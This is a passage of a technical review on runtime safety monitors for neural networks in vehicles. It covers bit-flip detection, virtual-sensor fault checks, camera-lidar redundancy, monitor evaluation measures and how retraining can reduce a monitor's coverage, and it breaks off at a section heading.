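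The harm from errors also doesn't add up from frame to frame. Ten missed faults in one second can cause at most one crash, and ten false alarms cause only one needless braking manoeuvre. Once the car is slowing down, another false alarm does little further harm, so it makes sense to use a filter with two thresholds, which requires less evidence to continue an alarm than to start one.

Over time, each false alarm can do more harm as the number of false alarms grows. Cheng and colleagues, who developed the two-threshold filter, warn that too many alarms may lead drivers to disengage the system, which would leave them unprotected when a real fault occurs. C_false then depends on the false-alarm rate, which in turn depends on the threshold that engineers are trying to derive from C_false. They would therefore have to choose a threshold, measure how drivers respond to the alarms, and adjust it.

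## Can anomaly detection catch corrupted calculations and bad virtual-sensor values?

A network can return a wrong output even when the scene is easy. The chip may make an error in the calculation, or a virtual sensor may return a wrong angle or temperature because one of its input signals has failed. In both cases, a monitor's chance of catching the suspect number depends largely on how far it lies from its usual range.

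### What a flipped bit does to a number

A computer stores each of a network's parameters and activations as a row of bits, each 0 or 1. Cosmic radiation or low-voltage operation can flip a bit, as Zhao, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026). The damage depends on which bit flips.

In the common 32-bit floating-point format, one bit is the sign *s*, eight bits form the exponent *E*, and 23 bits form the fraction *F*. Together they stand for

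value = (−1)^s × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + F / 2²³)

For 0.5, *s* and *F* are 0 and *E* is 126 (01111110 in binary). The table shows the values that result from flipping a single bit.

| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.50000006 |
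| Sign bit | −0.5 |

Any range check catches 1.7 × 10³⁸. The values 1.0 and 0.75 are as ordinary as 0.5, so a range check may accept both.

Error-correcting memory can repair a single flipped bit, but it usually can't correct several at once. It also needs extra chip area and computation, so designers often protect only selected parts of the memory. Some faults are easy to detect because the calculation ends in infinity or in "not a number", the format's code for an invalid result. The remaining faults cause silent data corruption, in which the network returns a normal-looking output that is wrong.

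### Limits on activations

A simple monitor for such faults works like the box monitors described earlier, but needs only one range per layer, from the smallest to the largest activation on training images. In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) tested it on three image classifiers. They flipped one random bit per image, in a parameter or an activation, and counted a fault as harmful if it changed a correct label to a wrong one.

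| Network | Flipped bit in | Harmful faults caught | Share of alarms with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | parameter | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| ResNet-50 | activation | 100% | 98.0% |
| VGG-16 | parameter | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| VGG-16 | activation | 100% | 82.0% |
| AlexNet | parameter | 98.9% | 100% |
| AlexNet | activation | 99.4% | 91.3% |

No anomaly detector for unfamiliar scenes comes close to these figures. The difference comes from the number format. Trained parameters are close to zero, so their top exponent bit is 0 and flipping it produces a huge value. The next three exponent bits are almost always 1, and flipping one of them makes the parameter smaller. More than 99% of the harmful parameter faults therefore came from the top exponent bit, which a random flip hits only one time in 32. Activations vary more, and in AlexNet the top bit accounted for only a quarter of the harmful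 activation faults. Flips in the fraction bits never changed a label.

A change from 0.5 to 1.0 stays within the limits, but such changes rarely alter a classifier's label, so they hardly lower the recall. A virtual sensor has less margin, because doubling a parameter in its last layer from 0.5 to 1.0 also doubles one neuron's contribution to the estimated angle, and the result may still look ordinary. The recall in the table therefore doesn't apply to networks that estimate a quantity.

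The monitor raised no alarm on the roughly 1,000 fault-free test images. The true false-alarm rate could still be 0.3%, or about 100 false alarms an hour at ten frames per second. The unjustified alarms in the last column of the table came from real bit flips that left the label correct.

The same limits can also repair the calculation. When Geissler and colleagues flipped ten sign or exponent bits in the parameters for each image, at least half of the labels became wrong. Setting every out-of-range activation to zero reduced this share to about 1%. Lowering these activations to the upper limit instead worked much less well in VGG-16 and AlexNet, probably because one corrupted parameter affects a whole map of activations, which are then all set to the maximum.

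In another test with traffic-camera pictures, flipped parameters mostly made the network output "car", while flipped activations mostly made it output "background", so that it missed a road user.

A flipped activation lasts only until the next frame overwrites it, while a flipped parameter affects every frame until the system reloads the network. A car that reacts only after three alarms in a row would therefore ignore a flipped activation but could still react to a flipped parameter.

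### A detector based on quantiles

Range limits miss faults that shift many activations slightly, as noise or blur in the image does. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023), in *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, built a detector for both kinds of shift. It is the only method for silent data corruption in the survey by Schotschneider and colleagues, and it works as follows:

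1. In each monitored layer, the detector adds up the activations of each channel, which gives one sum per channel.
2. It sorts the sums and reads off eleven quantiles: the minimum, the 10th percentile, the 20th, and so on up to the maximum.
3. It compares each quantile *q* with the lowest and highest value that this quantile took on fault-free training images, q_min and q_max.
4. It converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. For any *q* at or above q_min, the number is essentially ½ · [tanh((q − q_max) / |q_max|) + 1].
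5. A decision tree, which is a chain of yes-or-no questions about these numbers, decides whether there is a fault and of which type.

If q_max is 40, a quantile of 20 maps to 0.27, one of 40 to 0.5, and one of 120 to 0.98. A flipped exponent bit typically pushes only the top quantile close to 1 at first, whereas noise moves many quantiles a little. Engineers can read the questions in the tree to see which quantile caused an alarm.

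The team tested two image classifiers and three object detectors (YOLOv3, SSD and RetinaNet), running each detector on both everyday photographs and KITTI's road scenes. The faults were single bit flips in parameters or activations, and noise, blur or low contrast in the input image. For object detectors, a fault counted if it increased the number of missed or falsely reported objects.

| | All layers monitored | Two or three layers monitored |
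|---|---|---|
| Harmful faults caught | 98–99% | 96–99.5% |
| Share of alarms that were right | 96–98% | 92–97% |

Monitoring two or three layers increased computing time by 0.3% to 1.6% for the object detectors, but by 11% for ResNet-50 and 54% for the small AlexNet. One of the monitored layers usually has to be near the end of the network, because the monitor can't detect bits that flip after the last layer it checks.

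The test data contained about two faulty cases for every fault-free one, so the share of alarms that were correct is much higher than it would be in a car. At that ratio, the figures for all layers imply false alarms on roughly 5% to 8% of fault-free images. Geissler and colleagues also report true-negative rates of 99.6% to 99.8%, but they calculate these per fault type, so images with a different fault presumably count as negatives too.

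If a harmful bit flip affected one frame in a million, even a false-alarm rate of 0.2% would mean that only about one alarm in 2,000 was correct. The plain activation limits are the better choice against flipped exponent bits, and the quantiles are worth using only if engineers also want to detect noise and blur.

The decision tree also learned from examples of the same fault types it was tested on. To get enough harmful memory faults, the team ran extra tests that flipped only the three highest exponent bits, where flips are easiest to notice. Even so, recall for memory faults alone fell to 90.6% in the worst case, which was RetinaNet on everyday photographs.

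### Hardware faults beyond the single flipped bit

Two studies from 2026 suggest that random single-bit flips are too mild a test. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulates faults in the logic gates of a graphics processor, using more than three million simulator hours. Single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors. Other faults turned results into zero, infinity or "not a number", and the errors recurred at regular intervals that matched the groups of threads the processor runs together.

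An activation limit catches infinity but not zero, since zero is a normal activation. A detector that tracks low quantiles might detect many values becoming zero, but neither study by Geissler's group tested such faults.

Zhao and colleagues built software that searches for the parameter bits whose flips change a car's driving most, for instance by causing unintended acceleration or steering, and for the moment when a flip is most dangerous. On networks from a production driver-assistance system, it found almost 30 times as many critical faults as the best alternative search method. Tests that flip bits at random may therefore miss many of the worst cases.

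### Recognising a faulty signal from its recent values

A virtual sensor depends on signals that the car's control units exchange, such as speed and steering-wheel angle. Weber's 2019 doctoral thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Untersuchungen zur Anomalieerkennung in automotive Steuergeräten durch verteilte Observer*, examined whether a monitor can recognise faults in the speed signal from only the signal's last few values.

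The recordings contained one speed value per second. Weber inserted 260 artificial faults of 13 types into the validation drives and another 260 into the test drives. The faults included frozen values, jumps, spikes, noise, oscillations, constant offsets and gradual drifts. Most were between 0.7 and 2 times as large as the largest comparable change in the training data, so the smallest ones resembled normal driving.

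The simplest monitor limited how fast the speed could change and how fast that rate could change. The others were autoencoders, which reconstructed the last four or six values and raised an alarm if the reconstruction error exceeded the largest error on the training data.

| Monitor | Faults caught, validation drives | Faults caught, test drives |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on rates of change | 60.4% | similar |
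| Autoencoder with 24 connections | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| Autoencoder with 2,160 connections | 89.2% | 85.8% |

None of these monitors raised a false alarm in either set, each about seven and a half hours long. The result is fragile, because a second autoencoder with the same 2,160 connections but different random starting values raised two false alarms on the test drives, or about one every four hours.

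Frozen values were the hardest to catch. When a car travels on a motorway under cruise control, a frozen speed signal looks the same as a correct one.

Another problem came from a training drive that included braking from about 80 km/h to a standstill in five seconds. The first autoencoders reconstructed it so badly that their thresholds rose several-hundredfold, and they then caught only about 30% of the faults. Weber removed this drive and two others with unusual speed changes from the training data, which made the much better results in the table possible. However, the monitor would now flag a real stop of this kind as a fault, just when stability control most depends on the speed signal.

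### A physical model as a safeguard for the roll angle

A monitor can do more if it has a second way to calculate the same quantity. One example is the roll angle, which is how far a car's body leans sideways in a bend. Stability systems need it to prevent rollovers, but measuring it with a dual-antenna GPS receiver is very expensive, according to *A Sensor Fusion Method Based on an Integrated Neural Network* (2016).

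At the University of Duisburg-Essen, Sieberg and Schramm (2022), in *Ensuring the Reliability of Virtual Sensors Based on Artificial Intelligence*, combined a neural network with a physical model. The network estimates the roll angle from the steering-wheel angle, the speed, the yaw rate and the commands to the active suspension. The physical model uses the measured lateral acceleration instead. It balances the torques on the car's body:

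J·φ̈ = h·m·a·cos φ + h·m·g·sin φ − torques of springs, dampers and stabilisers

Here φ is the roll angle and φ̈ its acceleration, *J* the body's resistance to rolling, *m* its mass, *h* the height of its centre of gravity above the roll axis, *a* the lateral acceleration, and *g* the acceleration of gravity. Every millisecond, the software calculates φ̈ and adds up the changes to get a new roll angle.

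The safeguard doesn't raise an alarm when the two estimates differ. It checks how familiar the network's inputs are. For this purpose, the researchers divided the range of possible inputs into a grid of cells and counted the training examples in each. The confidence in the network is

τ = (training examples in the current cell) / (training examples in the fullest cell)

A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain estimates, then blends the two angles. In simplified form,

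result = model's angle + K · (network's angle − model's angle)

where *K* lies between 0 and 1 and rises with τ. At τ = 0 the filter relies on the physical model alone. The network therefore loses its influence gradually as its inputs become rarer, and there is no alarm threshold to choose.

#### Three faults in the steering signal

Sieberg and Schramm tested the method in a simulation of a car cornering at 90 km/h on a circle with a 100 m radius. They manipulated only the steering-wheel signal, in three ways: a drift of 3.5° per second, an offset of 165° for five seconds, and a complete failure. With the offset, the network's output showed the car leaning to the wrong side. In all three cases, the confidence fell to zero and the combined estimate followed the physical model, which doesn't use the steering signal.

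An offset of 165° is nearly half a turn of the wheel. A much smaller offset could leave the inputs in the same cell or move them to another well-filled cell, so the confidence would stay high even though the network's angle was wrong. The safeguard also doesn't monitor the lateral-acceleration sensor. If that sensor failed in an unfamiliar situation, the filter would rely on the wrong estimate.

The formula for τ can also assign low confidence to situations that the network has learned well. If the fullest cell, for driving straight ahead, holds 100,000 training examples and a cell for hard cornering holds 1,000, the confidence in hard cornering is 0.01, even though 1,000 examples may be enough for the network to learn it.

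#### A lap of a racetrack

On a simulated lap of the Hockenheimring, most situations were unfamiliar to the network. The table gives the root mean square error, a kind of average in which large errors count more.

| Estimate | Error in radians | Error in degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.0093 | 0.53° |
| Physical model alone | 0.0056 | 0.32° |
| Combination | 0.0047 | 0.27° |

The physical model was more accurate than the network overall, but the network did better in some parts of the lap, so combining them was more accurate than using either alone. A real car would be a harder test for the physical model. Its equation requires the body's mass, the height of its centre of gravity and the stiffness of its springs, which engineers can look up in a simulation.

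### Running the network twice

Where no second model exists, a monitor can use the network itself. Kühne, März and Gühmann (2021), in *Securing Deep Learning Models with Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection*, did this for a network that estimates the wall temperature of an exhaust catalyst. An autoencoder rebuilds the network's input, and the network then makes two estimates, one from the original input and one from the rebuilt version. The difference between them serves to predict the network's error:

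estimated error = σ · |estimate from original input − estimate from rebuilt input|

The factor σ, 1.16 here, is chosen on normal data so that the estimated error matches the actual error as closely as possible. The estimated error has the same unit as the output, in this case degrees Celsius, so it is easier to interpret than an autoencoder's reconstruction error. An engineer still has to decide how large an estimated error is acceptable.

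This method ignores unfamiliar details that don't affect the output. On a general time-series classification dataset with 25 classes, strong noise pushed every sample over the threshold of an ordinary autoencoder monitor. The double calculation still accepted 89% of the samples, and only 1.5% of those had a wrong label.

For the catalyst, Kühne and colleagues added faults to the input temperature in simulated data and measured the difference between the estimated and actual errors.

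| Fault in the input temperature | Average gap between estimated and actual error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.63 |
| Noise of 5 °C | 0.60 |
| Noise of 10 °C | 0.67 |
| Delay of 2 seconds | 1.26 |

Noise made almost no difference to the quality of the error estimate, while a delay doubled the gap. A delayed temperature curve consists of normal values, and the network receives only the last two time steps, so the autoencoder can probably rebuild the input well. The two estimates would then agree and both be wrong. The researchers give sensor drift as one motive for their work but didn't test it. A slow drift could cause the same problem, since each pair of successive values looks normal.

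### The rotor angle of an electric motor

A 2025 white paper by the chipmaker Infineon and the research institute Fraunhofer IKS describes a virtual sensor with much tighter timing (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control*). Controlling an electric motor requires the rotor's angle, and a network estimates the sine and cosine of that angle from the motor's currents and voltages. The team allowed an error of 3°. At the test motor's 6,000 revolutions per minute, the rotor turns that far in 83 microseconds.

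The team first measured which input faults the network tolerates. More than 95% of its estimates stayed within 3° despite moderate noise, scaling errors of up to 5%, and values that were briefly missing or frozen. A constant offset (bias) or a time shift could push the error over the limit.

They then tested four anomaly detectors on the inputs. Two are distance-based. The other two are density-based, one using smooth curves (kernel density) and the other histograms. The table shows the approximate share of samples each detector flagged at the strongest level of each fault.

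| Fault | Alarm wanted? | Mahalanobis distance | Simplified distance | Kernel density | Histograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | yes | 20% | 5% | 50% | 65% |
| Time shift | yes | 78% | 5% | 75% | 65% |
| Noise | yes | 90% | 42% | 95% | 100% |
| Scaling error | no | 60% | 18% | 78% | 83% |
| Frozen, missing or disturbed values | no | 3% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The histograms caught the most bias and noise, but they also raised the most unwanted alarms over scaling errors. The white paper is inconsistent here, since it elsewhere describes large scaling errors as harmful. Under light loads, where the team wanted few alarms, the four detectors flagged up to 35%, 45%, 75% and 90% of samples. The good results in the last row mean little, because the test altered only about 1% of the samples. Even a detector that flagged every altered sample would have reached only a few percent.

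Scholz and colleagues conclude that detecting unfamiliar inputs may not be enough, and suggest sanity checks elsewhere in the system for bias, scaling errors and time shifts. In a three-phase motor without a neutral wire, the three currents always add up to zero, so a monitor can check for bias by adding the measured currents. If one sensor reads 0.5 A too high, the sum is 0.5 A at any load. This check needs no training data, but it works only if the car measures all three currents. Some systems measure two and calculate the third from them, which makes the sum zero even when a sensor is wrong.

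Another check tests whether the sine and cosine that the network outputs are consistent with each other. Their squares must add up to 1, so an output of 0.6 and 0.6, whose squares add up to 0.72, can't be right. But if the network outputs the exact sine and cosine of an angle that is 10° off, the squares still add up to 1 and the check doesn't detect the error.

The earlier results on bit flips also do not fully apply to the motor network, because Infineon's tools convert it to fixed-point numbers, which have no exponent. In a 16-bit format with 12 bits after the binary point, flipping the largest bit below the sign turns 0.5 into 4.5. No flip can produce a value near 10³⁸, so corrupted values would be much harder to catch with activation limits.

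### When a physical model is too inaccurate to judge the network

The sum of the currents is exact, apart from measurement noise. But most physical models are approximations, so when a network disagrees with such a model, a monitor comparing them can't determine which is wrong.

Suppose the physical model's roll-angle errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.32°, and a monitor raised an alarm whenever the network and the model differed by more than 0.5°. The monitor would flag even a perfect network on about 12% of its estimates. A limit of 1° would reduce this to about 0.2%, but would miss many network errors of up to 1°. For the sideslip network from the first section, a physical model accurate to about 1° could reveal the worst error of 8.23°, provided that the model still worked at the limit of the tyres' grip, but it would be too inaccurate to check the average error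 of 0.16°.

A physical model can also share the network's mistaken assumptions. A car might lean 3° in a certain bend with only the driver on board. If passengers and luggage make the body 20% heavier, the lean increases to at least 3.6°, but a physical model that uses the old mass still calculates 3°. A network trained only on drives in a lightly loaded car may also return about 3°. A monitor that compares the two estimates then accepts the error because they agree.

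## Can several checks cover one another's gaps?

A second check is useful only if it catches faults that the first one misses. Suppose a camera detector and a lidar detector each miss 1% of pedestrians. If their misses are independent, both detectors miss 1% × 1% = 0.01% of pedestrians. But if the lidar detector misses 30% of the pedestrians that the camera detector misses, both miss 1% × 30% = 0.3%, thirty times as many. Testing each detector separately gives a miss rate of 1% in either case, so it can't show whether their misses are independent.

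Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a formula for two networks that are each wrong with a small probability *p*:

P(both wrong) ≈ ρ·p + p²

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. In the pedestrian example, ρ is about 0.29. The same correlation multiplies joint errors by a larger factor when the detectors are more accurate. With ρ = 0.01, joint errors are about twice as common as under independence if p is 1%, and about 100 times as common if p is 0.01%.

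Showing that two networks are nearly independent is no easier than testing them as a pair. For *p* = 0.01%, showing with 95% confidence that ρ is no larger than *p* takes about 380 million labelled examples. Showing directly that the pair fails less than once in 100 million cases takes about 300 million examples without a joint failure.

### What makes two checks fail differently?

Gottschalk and colleagues measured error correlations between pairs of small networks that classify handwritten letters or CIFAR-10 pictures.

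| Training data | Network design | Correlation, letters | Correlation, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Same | Different | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Different | Same | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Different | Different | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Changing the design made almost no difference, while separate training data helped a little. Different views of the object helped more. When five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the average correlation fell to 0.24. But all five were still wrong on about 3% of the digits, compared with the roughly 0.1% expected if their errors had been independent.

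Errors coincided most often where both networks were confident. On the half of the letters with the highest confidence, the correlation between their errors was at least 0.96, even for networks trained on different data. Some of these shared errors may be mislabelled letters that both networks classified correctly. Still, comparing two networks seems least effective against confident errors, which a confidence threshold also misses. Penalising networks during training for making the same mistakes reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%.

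These are toy networks, and a camera and a lidar differ far more than two views of a digit do. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same nuScenes drives and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The table is calculated from their results.

| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
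|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |
| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 29.4% | 37.1% |
| Within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| Beyond 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |

Within 10 m, the lidar detector also missed 28% of the objects that the camera detector missed. A monitor that compared the two would reveal 72% of the camera's misses at this range, but only 42% of its misses overall. The miss rates are high partly because the test requires accurate positions. The reported box must overlap the true one by a set amount when seen from above, so a pedestrian reported about 35 cm from the right place can count as missed.

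Cameras and lidars both struggle with small or distant objects and with bad weather. Fog scatters the light they rely on but hardly affects radar, which has other weaknesses, such as ghost objects caused by reflected signals. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists faults of all three sensors by cause and provides software that adds 94 kinds of artificial fault to recorded data. Engineers could use the software to measure how often one cause makes two checks fail at once, but the published examples only illustrate the faults.

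In *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, Kaakai and Raffi (2023) state the general design principle that a monitor should share no dangerous failure mode with the function it monitors. A monitor that reads the network's activations can hardly meet this requirement, because it depends on the same features as the network.

Kaakai and Raffi also propose checks over different periods: one for the current output, one for recent oscillations, and one for trends that will soon cross a limit. They report results only for checks on the current input, which were used to detect blurred, dark or overexposed photographs of welds in a car factory. These checks detected 90% to 100% of the degraded images, but between a fifth and a third of their alarms were false.

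### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

To compare combinations of monitors, engineers need to measure how much each monitor adds and what it costs. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures for this, which *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* has since applied to a road-vehicle monitor. Dario and colleagues use a simplified version in which each measure is a share of all test images:

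- *Safety gain:* the network is wrong and the monitor raises an alarm.
- *Residual hazard:* the network is wrong and the monitor accepts the output.
- *Availability cost:* the network is right and the monitor raises an alarm.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate. The monitor's recall is the safety gain divided by that error rate, and its false-alarm rate is the availability cost divided by the share of correct outputs.

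Dario and colleagues applied these measures to their runway detector for landing aircraft, using 2,212 artificial images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, reported a false one or placed its box too inaccurately, and 20.2% of the images were errors.

They then connected three monitors in series. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the ODD, the second whether four image statistics are within their usual ranges, and the third whether the network's activations lie inside boxes built from correct detections. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the others.

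| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Monitor recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – | – |
| Position and attitude | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| Image statistics | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Activations | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

The monitors' individual gains add up to 0.127, and the combination achieved 0.097, so the monitors mostly caught different errors. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the three kinds of monitor complement each other. The combination halved the residual hazard, but the false alarms also accumulated, and it rejected 31.1% of all images even though the network had handled them correctly.

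Monitors that raise alarms at random also catch mostly different errors, so a combination with little overlap isn't necessarily useful. The three monitors together rejected 40.8% of the images and achieved a safety gain of 0.097. Rejecting the same share at random would still have given a gain of 0.082. Each of the first two monitors was barely better than chance, flagging wrong outputs hardly more often than correct ones.

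The accepted images show the same problem. Without a monitor, 20.2% of the outputs the system used were wrong. The activation monitor alone lowered this to 18.1% and left 89% of the images usable. Adding the other two monitors lowered it only to 17.7%, while the share of usable images fell to 59%.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the first monitor, which is meant to keep the system within its intended conditions whether or not the network's outputs are correct outside them. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

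### A monitor that misses nothing

The team also altered the test images with noise, blur, fog or extra brightness, at three strengths each. The position monitor can't detect such changes, so the team tested only the other two monitors. The table shows the results for noise.

| Noise | Network wrong | Image statistics: errors missed | Image statistics: images rejected | Activations: monitor recall | Activations: false-alarm rate |
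|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 31.9% | 0% | 99.8% | 12% | 17% |
| Medium | 60.0% | 0% | 100% | 6% | 37% |
| Strong | 81.6% | 0% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

The image-statistics monitor missed no errors here because it rejected practically every image. Under weak noise, the network still handled 68% of the images correctly, but the monitor rejected almost all of those too. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such disturbances are rare. In a car, whether it is acceptable would depend on how often weak noise occurs, for example at dusk.

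The activation monitor did worse than chance, raising alarms more often on correct outputs than on wrong ones. This is probably because it examines only the activations behind detected runways, so it raises no alarm when noise makes the network miss the runway. If so, it has the same gap as the plausibility rules that accept an empty object list.

Both monitors also missed many errors under medium frosted blur. The network was wrong on 38.6% of the blurred images, and the image-statistics monitor caught only about a sixth of these errors. Even with both monitors active, 41% of the accepted images had wrong outputs.

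### Comparing camera and lidar networks in a test car

The runway monitors all assess a single network. A function monitor, as researchers at Clausthal University of Technology use the term, compares the outputs of different perception networks. Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, describe one for a camera network and a lidar network:

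1. The monitor calculates a safe zone around the car from its speed, steering angle, braking ability and size.
2. It removes all objects outside this zone from both object lists.
3. If both lists are now empty, it returns "consistent".
4. Otherwise, it looks for pairs of objects whose class, distance, width and height differ by less than set limits.
5. If an object has found no partner within a time limit, the monitor returns "inconsistent". The time limit is necessary because the two sensors deliver data at different rates.

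The safe zone prevents alarms over distant objects that only one sensor can detect. But step 3 accepts every shared miss on an otherwise empty road, so if both networks overlook a pedestrian in front of the car, the monitor reports that they agree.

The team tested the method with a stationary one-eighth-scale model car. The monitor ignored a wooden dummy outside the zone, raised an alarm when only one network detected the dummy inside it, and accepted a traffic light that both networks detected. The two networks had the same basic design, and both lists apparently used distances from the same lidar camera, so an error in those distances would affect both lists equally and the comparison would not reveal it.

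*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to a full-size car. It combines a function monitor with an anomaly monitor, which checks for scenes unlike the training data. If the function monitor detects that one network deviates from the majority, the system excludes that network's output. If the anomaly monitor raises an alarm, the system is meant to switch to simpler software that involves no learning. This software groups nearby lidar points into clusters and fits simple shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. The system also records the scene for later training, and a remote operator can step in.

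The researchers installed both monitors in a Volkswagen ID.3 and drove it in a car park. In one test, they stuck a poster of a car on a box in the ID.3's path. The camera network detected a truck but the lidar network detected no vehicle, so the function monitor triggered an emergency stop. In the other test, a person lay on the ground. The anomaly monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the network on the recording, it recognised the person, and the anomaly monitor raised no alarm.

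Aslam and colleagues evaluated the monitors qualitatively, without reporting recall or a false-alarm rate, and tested each one separately. They did not test the switch to the fallback software, so it is unknown whether the car could keep driving safely after an alarm. The retraining result is narrow because the second run repeated the situation in the recording. The fallback also uses lidar, so a lidar fault could disable both it and the lidar network.

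### Which source is wrong?

When two sources disagree, at least one of them is wrong or incomplete, but the comparison doesn't show which. The test car had only two perception networks, so it couldn't settle a disagreement by majority vote. It stopped in front of the poster without determining whether the obstacle was a truck. Stopping was reasonable because a solid box was in the way.

A third source allows a majority vote, but the vote can fail when more than one source is wrong. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) analyses when a set of consistency checks can identify the faulty component, and in its example they can do so only if there is a single fault. Suppose a lidar network reports a pedestrian whom the camera and radar networks have both missed. The camera and radar agree with each other, so a majority vote would exclude the only correct output.

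Checks on a single source can help resolve such cases. An underexposed image suggests a camera fault, and many lidar points at exactly the same position suggest a lidar fault. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) combines both kinds of check in a diagnostic graph, which links each check to the components it tests. Software can then search for the set of faults that best explains which checks failed.

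Sensor fusion avoids the vote by merging the data before detecting objects. But Possenti and colleagues point out that fusion can compensate for a degraded sensor without identifying it. The car may then continue driving with less redundancy than its engineers assumed.

The car also needs a rule for objects that only one source reports. In the nuScenes test, accepting every object that either detector found would have left 5.2% of the objects within 10 m undetected, compared with 29.1% if both detectors had to agree. But the first rule also accepts every false detection from either network, including the truck on the poster.

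Cao and colleagues looked for patterns that show which sensor to trust. For example, if a traffic cone or pedestrian reflects fewer than five lidar points, they recommend trusting the camera. The supporting rules held in only 54% to 67% of cases. The rules also come from a database of real objects, so they describe which detector tends to miss an object that is there. A car can't use them to estimate how likely it is that a pedestrian reported only by the camera exists.

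### Can training the network make its monitor less effective?

A monitor's recall depends on which errors the network makes, and training changes those errors. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) studied this effect by training an end-to-end driving network in the CARLA simulator and saving five successive versions. They used the same monitor throughout, a conventional program that tracked obstacles with lidar and braked before a collision.

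Each version drove 2,400 test scenarios without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed every drive with the monitor, allowing it to brake during the last two seconds before a crash. They call the share of crashes it prevented its coverage, so

crashes with monitor = crashes without monitor × (1 − coverage)

The table compares the second version with the fifth, which had received more training.

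| | Version 2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal traffic** | | |
| Crashes per km without monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Coverage | 76% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| **Twice as many vehicles** | | |
| Crashes per km without monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Coverage | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

Version 5 drove better, but the car as a whole was slightly less safe in normal traffic and had 18% more crashes in heavy traffic. The extra training had mainly removed crashes that the monitor could have prevented anyway. An engineer who assumed that the monitor's coverage had stayed the same would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre across four traffic conditions, but the actual average was 0.174.

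The car was still safer with version 5 than with version 1 in all four conditions, so training didn't make it less safe overall. Terrosi and colleagues stress that their simulated car was immature, crashing every few kilometres, and that their method didn't allow for accidents caused by the monitor braking unnecessarily. They present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is.

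The result calls into question the common practice of estimating safety by measuring the network's error rate and the monitor's recall separately, then multiplying the error rate by the share of errors the monitor misses. The earlier estimate for TRIM, that a detector with a tenth of the errors would leave a tenth as many undetected, relied on recall staying the same. Engineers therefore have to test the network and monitor together, and retest them after each update, even when the monitor, like this one, never reads the network's activations.

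The retraining loop in the Connected Dependability Cage could strengthen this effect. It collects scenes that triggered a monitor's alarm and uses them to improve the network. If this works, the network makes fewer of the errors that the monitors catch, but errors that both monitors miss never enter the new training data. The car should become safer, but the monitors would miss a growing share of its remaining errors. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether training a network on its monitor's alarms would reduce coverage further, but they haven't tested it.

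## What must follow an alarm, and what must be shown before the monitor is trusted?

An alarm prevents harm only if the car then does something safer than using the suspect output, and starts early enough. Suppose a car travelling at speed *v* will reach a stationary pedestrian in *T* seconds, and its brakes can slow it by *a* metres per second each second. Stopping takes v²/(2a) metres, a distance the car covers in v/(2a) seconds at its current speed. The time left for detecting the pedestrian, checking the output and choosing a reaction is therefore

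time left = T − v/(2a)

With T = 4 seconds and a = 6 m/s², this gives 2.8 seconds at 50 km/h, 1.7 seconds at 100 km/h and 1.0 second at 130 km/h. At 50 km/h, the vehicle travels 14 m for each second the monitor spends gathering evidence. The rain monitors in the simulated braking test needed 0.6 to 1.0 seconds, which is short enough in a town but could take all the available time on a motorway.

### Five reactions and their costs

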